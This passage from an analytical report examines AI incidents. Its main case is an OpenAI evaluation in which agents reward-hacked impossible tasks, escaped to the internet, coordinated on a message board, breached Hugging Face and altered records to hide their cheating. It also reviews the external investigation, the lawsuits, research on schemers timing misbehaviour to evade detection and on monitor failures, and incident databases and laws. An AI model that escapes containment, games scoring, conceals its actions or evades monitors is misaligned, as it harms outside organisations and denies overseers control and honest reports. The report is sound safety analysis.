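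The same article reports a criticism of how the July test was scored. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors pointed out that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a fail is worth 0. An agent that cannot solve its task gets 0 if it stops. If one attempt at cheating in five succeeds, cheating earns 0.2 points on average. With a penalty of *c* points for getting caught, the average becomes

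0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × *c*

which is below zero only if *c* is greater than 0.25. A smaller penalty would still leave cheating as the better choice.

An evaluation normally measures a model without retraining it, so the scoring in July could affect only agents that reasoned about it, unless training had used the same rule. Many agents did reason about it. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but a published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect, wrongly, that the scorer would also check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get past this check. OpenAI had not included one, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

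This complicates Knox's argument, because the agents expected to fail if the scorer caught them, and responded by trying to hide what they had done. At least 20 percent of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed an interest in altering those records, and about 7 percent made small alterations. A penalty for cheating could encourage more concealment unless an agent is also rewarded for reporting that its task is impossible. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of scoring that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

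Defenders of the accident framing can treat each reward hack as an error in one task, and OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of those it has observed. But Financiarul reports that AI companies run tens of thousands of reinforcement learning exercises at once and rely on other AI models to supervise them. At that scale, developers who fix one loophole at a time will probably leave others for the model to learn from.

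### The same model under a different arrangement

After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its commercial products to test how much the models' setup had mattered. It found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold.

The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI says the tendency "can drop" by this much, which may describe the best result rather than the average. A hundredfold reduction applied crudely to the 700 attacking agents would leave seven. Seven could still have done damage, since a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. But they would have had far less help, and perhaps too few participants for a useful message board. Even a much smaller reduction would show that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting and was not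 a fixed property of the model.

OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of its usual safeguards, since a filter that blocks attacks would make it impossible to measure how well a model can attack. This does not justify leaving out the monitors, which read the reasoning an agent writes as it works and alert staff to signs of misconduct. A monitor that only watches does not change the result of a test. Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations.

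OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. The alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

### The warnings and the first repair

Staff received an alert before the attack. On 27 June they traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In Constantin's summary of the company's account (*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. This summary combines two separate failures. In late May, the people who noticed the problem did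 not get the information to those who would later need it. In June, people with some of the information decided the problem was not serious enough to stop the test.

The decision may be an early sign of normalization of deviance, although a few weeks is a short time for a departure from safe practice to become routine. It also resembles the Patriot failure at Dhahran, where the people who understood the timing error were not in touch with the soldiers exposed to it.

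After the outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. The responders closed the weakness the agents had used, replaced the service and told its developer about the flaw. By 8 July, less than two days after the replacement came online, agents had reached the internet by another route.

OpenAI had repaired a faulty part but kept the setup around it. It still gave persistent agents impossible tasks, connected them to a shared service with internet access, and ran the evaluation without the monitors it used elsewhere. The repair worked for the flaw it addressed, but the agents found a second one that nobody had known about.

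The accident framing is right that parts failed. The service had flaws its developer hadn't known about, and the agents broke an explicit instruction to use only the specified weakness. One could also argue that a more thorough repair would have succeeded. OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' internet access through several independent controls, so that compromising one service should no longer be enough to escape. But this remedy is based on the assumption that parts will fail, and it limits the consequences when they do.

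OpenAI says its new rules also make clearer who can halt a run and who can approve a restart. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They must now justify continuing, whereas in June they had to justify stopping, as NASA's managers required of the engineers who doubted Challenger's seals.

### What the outside investigators could examine

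OpenAI invited two research organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood, spent six days on site at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

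| Possible cause | Was it within the investigators' scope? |
|---|---|
| Features of ExploitGym, such as impossible tasks | Yes |
| Agents' influence on one another | Yes |
| Behaviour learned in training | No |
| Missing monitors and other safeguards | No |
| The response to the late-May warnings | No, because the period began a month later |
| A wider pattern of similar incidents | No |

An investigation on these terms could find causes in the test and in the agents, but could hardly find any in OpenAI's training, monitoring or management, so the lack of such findings is not evidence that those causes were unimportant. The dates also excluded the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Almost all the records the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later, so they could not directly observe how the behaviour had developed since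 May.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and say the company willingly provided more data when they found gaps. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

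The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's deceptive conduct was malicious. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. If a tendency to cooperate with other agents affected both the attack and the analysis of it, this would be a common-cause failure, a familiar problem in safeguard design.

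The Decoder reports that shortly before METR agreed to these terms, it had called for broader ones, under which independent experts would lead or review such investigations with access to the models and their training data. With that access, the investigators could have tested whether training had caused the behaviour instead of leaving the question to the company.

### California's explanation

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and blamed the company's management. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, says he accused the company of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users.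 A coalition of 15 states also blames inadequate safeguards and oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That announcement says OpenAI had released the experimental model, but the company was still testing it internally.

OpenAI's own account supports the part of this explanation about monitoring. The claim about culture is harder to prove because it requires evidence that people left out the monitors, or let the June run continue, to save time or money. OpenAI's technical report records the on-call staff's advice but not the reasons for it. The staff may have been under pressure to finish the evaluation, or they may have thought the agents could do no harm outside the test.

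OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence against Bonta's description. The company paused part of its training and delayed its largest planned run, which it says came at significant cost. In September it decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems. But organisations often become more cautious after a public failure, so these decisions are weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities in June.

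Internal messages from May to July would be better evidence, and a lawsuit can sometimes force a company to produce them. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiry by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted letters (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

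### Recurrence at OpenAI

If the July attack was an outlier, similar events should be uncommon. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of those cases public by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief and harmless.

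Eighty cases could also be a tiny fraction of all the tests that OpenAI ran, so "rare" is ambiguous. Escapes can be very unusual for any one agent and still happen every few weeks at a company that launches tens of thousands of agents for a single evaluation. Someone deciding whether to trust one agent needs the rate per agent, while an outside organisation that might be attacked needs to know how often escapes happen across the whole company.

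An episode on 20 September is more informative than the total because it came after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to the complaint, an agent in a training run escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, the new monitoring worked far better than the process for stopping a run. OpenAI allows staff 30 minutes for its most serious alerts, though it may not have classed this alert as one of them.

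The September escape would not clearly count as a variant of the July attack under the test that Atherton and McGregor propose for the AI Incident Database. In both, an OpenAI research model got out of its test environment, but it may not have been the same model, and contacting a chatbot is much less harmful than breaking into a company. The fact that a model escaped again after the repair without carrying out a comparable attack is some evidence that the later safeguards reduced the damage.

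### A shared structure or a shared mistake?

OpenAI answered the lawsuit by telling CBS News that California was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". In August it had called the attack an outlier. The two statements are compatible if agents often misbehave and only this combination was rare. But if every major lab has the problem, OpenAI can no longer rely much on the incident's rarity.

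Other records also suggest the problem extends beyond one company. The Decoder reports that METR has counted 44 cases at the large AI companies in which an agent escaped from a test, invented results or did something its user had not wanted. Financiarul's summary of the Fortune article gives a total of more than 100 incidents, including attacks on outside organisations by agents from leading laboratories. The totals probably overlap and may use different definitions, so they can't simply be added together. The incidents also differ in severity, since a faked result is much less serious than an attack.

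Similar incidents at several companies could have a shared structural cause. The companies use similar reinforcement learning methods on huge numbers of tasks, and they compete to release capable models quickly. If these conditions produce agents that break rules to finish a task, better software at one company will not solve the problem for the others.

The companies could also share a supplier. If four companies tested their agents in an environment built by the same contractor, and the contractor had mistakenly left it connected to the internet, all four might report an escape. Those reports would be evidence of one mistake, not four independent failures. The accident framing would explain them well if the escapes stopped at all four companies after the contractor fixed the mistake.

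A faulty benchmark from one supplier cannot explain OpenAI's own record of incidents. The events of May arose from training tasks unrelated to ExploitGym, and the agents in July escaped through a service that OpenAI ran itself. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have reportedly also set up unauthorised message boards. A contractor's mistake could give agents a place to leave messages, but would not explain why they used it to cooperate on tasks they were meant to do alone.

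Both explanations can apply to the same event. A contractor's mistake may open a way out of a test, while training affects whether an agent uses it to attack someone. To separate the two, an investigator could put models from several laboratories in the same environment, with the same accidental connection to a simulated internet, and compare how often each model leaves its task. If nearly all of them did, that would suggest a cause common to how the laboratories train their models. If only one did, its developer would have to look for the cause in how it trained that model.

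## Measuring failure through repeated trials and incident records

A single failure does not show whether an AI system would fail in the same way again. To find out, researchers can give a model the same task many times and measure how often it fails under controlled conditions, or they can look for patterns in records of past harm. These records cover events outside the laboratory but leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong.

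### Scattered and consistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used repeated trials to study how advanced models fail. A model might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal. The researchers, working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know which kind of failure would be more common as models improve and tasks get harder.

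They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from that average from one attempt to the next. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every attempt, and close to 1 if the mistakes keep changing.

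A hypothetical health insurer receives equal numbers of five types of valid claim and is choosing between two models, each of which wrongly refuses 20 percent of claims. The consistent model refuses every physiotherapy claim and approves all others. The scattered model has a 20 percent chance of refusing each claim, whatever its type. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the correct answer is always 0. The scattered model's average answer is 0.2, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

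| | Consistent model | Scattered model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 20% | 20% |
| Bias², averaged over the five types | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

The two models need different repairs. If the insurer runs each claim through the scattered model five times and follows the majority, wrongful refusals fall from 20 percent to about 6 percent. The consistent model would still refuse every physiotherapy claim after five runs, but an auditor would notice its fault much sooner, and a single correction might remove it.

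Hägele and colleagues tested a similar repair on OpenAI's o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups. Doubling the group size halved the variance but left the bias unchanged. They warn that averaging is often impractical for agents, because real actions are hard to undo. At PocketOS, for example, the comparison would have had to happen before the agent sent its command to delete the volume.

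### What the trials found

The main trials used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models. Newer systems have since overtaken all of them. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, worked on 500 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being shut down. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

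On all these tasks, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared longer-than-median attempts at each question with shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The researchers picked out an extreme example in which Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

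Deliberately allowing more reasoning, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A long attempt may therefore be a sign that the task is hard for the model, rather than the reason its answers vary.

The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained very small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

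From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and that it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down.

The comparison does not fit the best-known industrial accidents very well. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS gave the same nose-down command whenever its sensor reading was too high, so its error-incoherence would have been zero in repeated trials with the same faulty sensor. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to which framing applies. Hägele and colleagues distinguish random behaviour from the pursuit of a goal, whereas the accident and structural framings differ on what would prevent the harm.

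### Why high variance does not establish incoherence

In ordinary speech, an agent is incoherent if its actions do not fit together. Error-incoherence compares separate attempts, so it cannot show whether the actions within one attempt fit together. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that variance rises on complex tasks but argues that calling this incoherence is a conceptual claim the measurement cannot support. RobertM makes a similar objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that they had not studied whether errors within a single attempt are related.

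A short calculation shows how far the two meanings can diverge. If a model fails a pass-or-fail test in a share *q* of its attempts, its error is *q*, its bias² is *q*² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Therefore

error-incoherence = *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q* = 1 − *q*

Any failure that occurs in 5 percent of attempts gets an incoherence score of 0.95, whatever its cause. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in July 2026 and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, the attack rate was 3.5 percent and the score would be 0.965. The attack would count as almost entirely incoherent, even though the agents shared information and worked towards a common aim.

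Hägele and colleagues found that scores rose on longer tasks, and the formula does not account for this rise. Models fail more often on harder tasks, which would lower the score on any single pass-or-fail test.

RobertM objected that the paper assumes away "deceptive schemers", models that hide a harmful aim. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. This holds if the schemer acts on nearly every attempt. But if it acts on only one attempt in a hundred to avoid detection, its error-incoherence is 0.99, which means almost all of its error is counted as variance rather than bias.

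The two also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM says that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein answers that error-incoherence rises with intelligence in two of the three main comparisons. But one of these is the experiment with very small models, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither provides much evidence about the most capable systems. Sohl-Dickstein considers the finding about task length far more robust, and he conceded that parts of the blog post were sloppy.

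Even the finding that longer attempts produce more varied answers may reflect the questions rather than the model. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify fewer of the available answers than a long one can. Researchers could check this by asking people to judge which answers a short argument can support, then comparing short and long attempts again on questions where both lengths can support the same answers.

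Kinne's other objection concerns what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model gives consistent answers that gradually stop matching reality. Hägele and colleagues tested fixed models against fixed answers, so they could not have detected drift. Repeating the tests over time against updated answers could reveal it as growing bias. Kinne founded a company that is developing a way to detect drift, so she has an interest in the question.

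Hägele and colleagues also make an exception to their forecast for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. They expect consistent error to dominate in those cases as models become more capable, because a capable model will reliably do what its training rewarded. They believe the goals in their own tasks were well specified, and therefore want more research on reward hacking. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, in which training had rewarded cheating, fits this exception.

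### Random errors and predictable harm

Even when a model's errors really are random, the harm can be predictable. If the insurer's scattered model handles 100,000 valid claims a year, it will wrongly refuse about 20,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies from year to year, is

√(100,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 126

In about 95 years out of 100, the total will be within roughly 250 of 20,000. Nobody can say which patients will be wrongly refused, but the insurer can forecast the number to within about 1 percent. Insurance companies use the same arithmetic to set premiums.

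The number of those patients who go without treatment depends on the appeals process. If one refused patient in four gives up, about 5,000 people a year will lose treatment that their policy covers. A faster appeals process could halve that number without any change to the model. The accident framing correctly describes each error as unforeseeable, but the structural framing explains why the harm recurs every year.

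The forecast would be less accurate if the errors had a shared cause. A faulty update might affect thousands of claims on one day and none on the next, so the total would vary far more than the formula predicts.

Hägele and colleagues varied the model, the question and the length of reasoning, but did not study how a model's permissions affect the harm its errors can do. In repeated trials, researchers can also hold the model constant and change its surroundings, as OpenAI did when it ran ExploitGym with its production setup. Testing two models, each with broad and narrow permissions, would show how much a better model and narrower permissions each reduce harm, and whether the better model still helps when permissions are narrow.

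### Failures in teams of agents

When several agents share a task, a failure can begin in one agent or in the way they work together. Cemri and colleagues classified such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their classification covers 1,642 traces, or records of agents' work, from seven software frameworks. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and problems with verifying the finished task.

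*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports shares of about 42, 37 and 21 percent for these categories in a smaller set of just over 200 traces. The shares may differ in the larger set. *Maat* (2026), which describes software for checking agents' work, omits the frequencies of individual failures because the figures had changed in the latest revision.

The system design category includes agents that disobey the task specification, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines as ignoring explicit task instructions. A more obedient model might well prevent these failures, and that is the remedy the accident framing recommends. The category's large share therefore supports the structural framing less than it seems to. The shares also depend on how the language model labelled the traces.

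Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they compare agents to people and write that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes having several agents do the same work and accepting the answer they agree on. This works for scattered errors, as it did for the insurer's scattered model. But if all the agents make the same mistake, their agreement makes it look more credible.

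*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links specific failures to how teams of agents were organised when estimating a probability. In one case, agents that criticised one another's work talked a correct minority out of its view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a third, agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. The paper suggests that developers may be able to predict a team's likely failures from its organisation alone. The three cases illustrate this idea, but testing it would require predicting the failures first and then running many teams.

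The arrangement also limits which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that work for different people and keep their information private. These agents share no conversation history, so they cannot have one of the original 14 failures, losing that history. They can, however, fail to discover that another agent has an ability they need.

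### How a harm enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database has collected reports since it launched in November 2020. Its founders were inspired by aviation's shared crash records. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors then review it and group it with other reports of the same event. The submitter needs only a plausible argument that an AI system was involved in a harm or near harm.

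*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses a copy of the database downloaded in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Each incident had between one and 58 reports. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports, and the most active were current or former editors. By October 2025, the database had passed 1,200 incidents.

That growth does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the database has no denominator. It counts harms but not the number of times people used AI without harm. The number of incidents it records depends on three quantities:

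recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

The following invented figures show how misleading the result can be:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that the press reports | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 200 |

Suppose that use of a system quadruples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and the share of incidents that get recorded doubles. Recorded incidents then quadruple, while total harm doubles, so a public authority might still have good reason to act. Waymo can account for growth in use in its safety comparisons because it knows how many miles its cars have driven.

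Only a small share of incidents may become public, even at a company that attracts close attention. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the cases in which it lost control of agents during testing.

The press also affects which harms enter the database. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that journalists favour incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. She expects the database to contain too many cases of deliberate misuse and too few of harm that results simply from how an organisation uses a system. Gradual harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, rarely produce a single event that a journalist can report. One entry can also cover any number of victims, since the database sometimes combines related harms that the media treated as one story.

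These biases mostly work against the structural framing. A crash has a date, a place and often a video, while the Dutch repayment rule affected one family at a time for years. Someone who searched only for striking events would find many apparent accidents and few harmful policies.

### Who responds after a harm

A company that admits an incident can supply details that journalists lack, so in 2023 the database began marking official responses from the developers and users of the systems involved. A response counts as long as it directly acknowledges the incident. Richards and colleagues found responses to 48 incidents, and only 5.8 percent of the incidents added since the effort began had a response.

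Many incidents involving large technology companies that both made and operated the system drew few or no formal responses, contrary to the expectation that identifiable companies would face more accountability. Incidents with no known developer, mostly involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), produced the strongest demands for new laws. There was also tentative evidence that companies respond more fully when an organisation is harmed than when an individual is. The comparison covered only 48 cases, and these patterns could partly reflect which incidents the press followed up.

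The low response rate explains why the database has contributed less to engineering than its founders hoped. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second because the NTSB had access to the car's recordings, but most database entries are based on news stories, which seldom contain enough detail to identify a faulty part or a dangerous connection. Richards and colleagues argue that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after a failure.

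### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already analysed, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Her definitions also fit the Tempe crash and the Dutch scandal:

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
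|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to cause harm | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user causes harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users faking celebrities' voices to spread hatred |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak data |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | Uber's software discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions |
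| Failure of human oversight | A person and a machine fail as a team | Uber's operator not watching the road |
| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting has harmful side effects | A fraud model exposing small mistakes to a ruinous penalty |

The first three mechanisms are intentional and the last three are unintentional. Only one of the six, AI failure, corresponds closely to a faulty component. Hoffmann argues that companies need a range of remedies, because better testing of a model does little to fix poor oversight or an unsuitable setting.

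The Tempe crash fits two categories, and Hoffmann acknowledges that several mechanisms often operate together. She also treats intention as a matter of degree, but where the evidence is unclear, she assumes that a harm was unintentional. Outsiders rarely know what managers discussed, so this assumption can put recklessness in the same group as honest error. Krueger complained about the same ambiguity in the word "accident".

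CSET also requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. This keeps vague accusations out of the data, but it excludes the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, such as an arms race that makes war more likely.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, since many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. The incidents show that simple systems can do serious damage, but nobody can compare their risks with those of advanced systems without knowing how many of each people use. Her study also predates the attack on Hugging Face.

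### The 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed someone under 18. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, a British-founded archive, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident, they chose the one failure most directly involved in the harm.

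| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Public reports overrepresent sudden, visible harms, so the researchers do not present these shares as the true frequencies of failures in children's use of AI. Two people coded each incident. On a sample of 150, their agreement about the type of failure had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, 0.67 supports only tentative conclusions, and firm ones need more than 0.80.

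The broad totals may be more reliable than that figure implies. Coders had the most trouble telling a breach of social expectations from a breach of rules, and improper use from malicious use. The two categories in each pair are in the same row of the table, so confusing them would not change its totals.

A larger problem is that Jiao and colleagues assign each incident only one cause. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a technical fault. Yet they also observe that the error was ordinary, and that the harm was severe because the procedure sent armed police without requiring a person to confirm the alarm. An analyst who asked which change would most reduce the harm might have put the case in the first row.

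The method can also make failures look more structural than they are. Snap put a chatbot in an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify this mainly as a breach of what people expect in that setting. But a model that reliably recognised and refused such conversations would have prevented much of the harm. The table shows how often each type of failure was nearest to a reported harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm each remedy would prevent.

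### What an investigator of agents needs

News reports are particularly inadequate for studying agent incidents, because the important evidence is usually in private records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of these incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from development and include training data, training methods, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the information the agent receives and its tools. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

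An investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The deletion at PocketOS shows what each could contribute:

| Evidence | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning | Whether the agent checked which data the volume held before deleting it |
| System documentation and access | Which safety rules the agent had received, and whether it repeats the mistake in a test |
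| Information about tools | What the token allowed, and whether the hosting service asked for confirmation |

An investigator with access to the system can run repeated trials. If the investigator recreated the situation 100 times and the agent deleted the volume twice, the deletion would look like a rare error. If the agent deleted it 90 times, the company could expect the same result wherever those conditions arose.

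Training can also make an agent's logged reasoning less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about reward hacking, and the model learned to hide its intentions. An investigator should therefore compare what an agent wrote with the commands it sent.

Ezell and colleagues drew on methods from aviation, including one that classifies causes at four levels, from organisational influences and poor supervision down to the unsafe act itself, but none of their own three categories is specifically for management. Even with a complete log of the agents at OpenAI, an investigator could not explain why staff let the evaluation continue in June without records of what the staff knew and who had the power to stop the run. Some laws now require companies to report or keep part of this information.

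### What a structural measure would record

A structural measure would describe a system's condition even when nothing goes wrong, so it would record hazards in the engineering sense. It would also have a denominator, since a company can count its own agents and safeguards. The cases suggest four quantities worth recording.

A company could measure an agent's excess permissions by counting the irreversible actions it can take without approval that its work doesn't require. At PocketOS, every volume that the domain token could delete would count as an excess permission. The count should give more weight to customer records than to test data. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by removing harmless permissions.

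**Safeguards with a shared cause of failure.** A company could count joint failures in a test. Suppose two monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 staged attacks. If their failures were independent, about 10 attacks would get past both:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

If many of the same attacks get past both monitors, the second adds far less protection than its own results suggest. Both might miss them because they run on the same model or read the same incomplete log. A test of both monitors covers only the attacks its designers thought of, so it cannot rule out other shared weaknesses.

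A company could track known hazards that remain unfixed by recording when each was first reported, who is responsible for it, and when a test confirmed that it was gone. At OpenAI, about 46 days passed between a team first seeing unauthorised internet access and the attack on Hugging Face. This measure is easy to manipulate, because a company can shorten its list of hazards by discouraging warnings. Counting the hazards that outsiders find first would help reveal this.

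**Time to stop a system.** This includes the time to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. The total has to be shorter than the time the system needs to cause serious harm:

detection + decision + shutdown < time to harm

In OpenAI's escape of September 2026, most of the reported delay came after detection, so faster detection alone would have made little difference. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so no human supervisor could realistically have stopped it in time. Railway's later remedy, a delay before deletions become final, gives people more time to intervene. Companies can measure how long they take to stop a system by running unannounced drills, which should include nights and weekends.

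Researchers would still have to show that these quantities predict harm. They could score many systems in advance, then record each system's use and incidents over the following year. They would compare systems that run the same model on similar work, to separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the model. If systems with excess permissions, overlapping safeguards, old hazards and slow shutdowns caused no more harm per use than the others, the structural framing would lose much of its support.

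## What laws and investigations ask after a failure

Most of the reporting that AI laws require concerns harm that has already happened, though a company could start recording its hazards at any time. Some legal duties begin with an event, such as a death that a company must report. Others apply to a system's design whether or not anything goes wrong, and only these can cover a dangerous design that has not yet caused harm. The laws of the European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois contain both kinds, but many of the duties had not taken effect by December 2026.

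### Events that companies have to report

The three American laws cover developers of frontier models, which are very large general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition applies only if the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

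California law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury from a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This counts even if no one is harmed, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

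The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds. A version of the Illinois bill published by the state's General Assembly has the same threshold for catastrophic risk, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the final act is largely modelled on the other two.

| Law | Events to report | Deadline | Who reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
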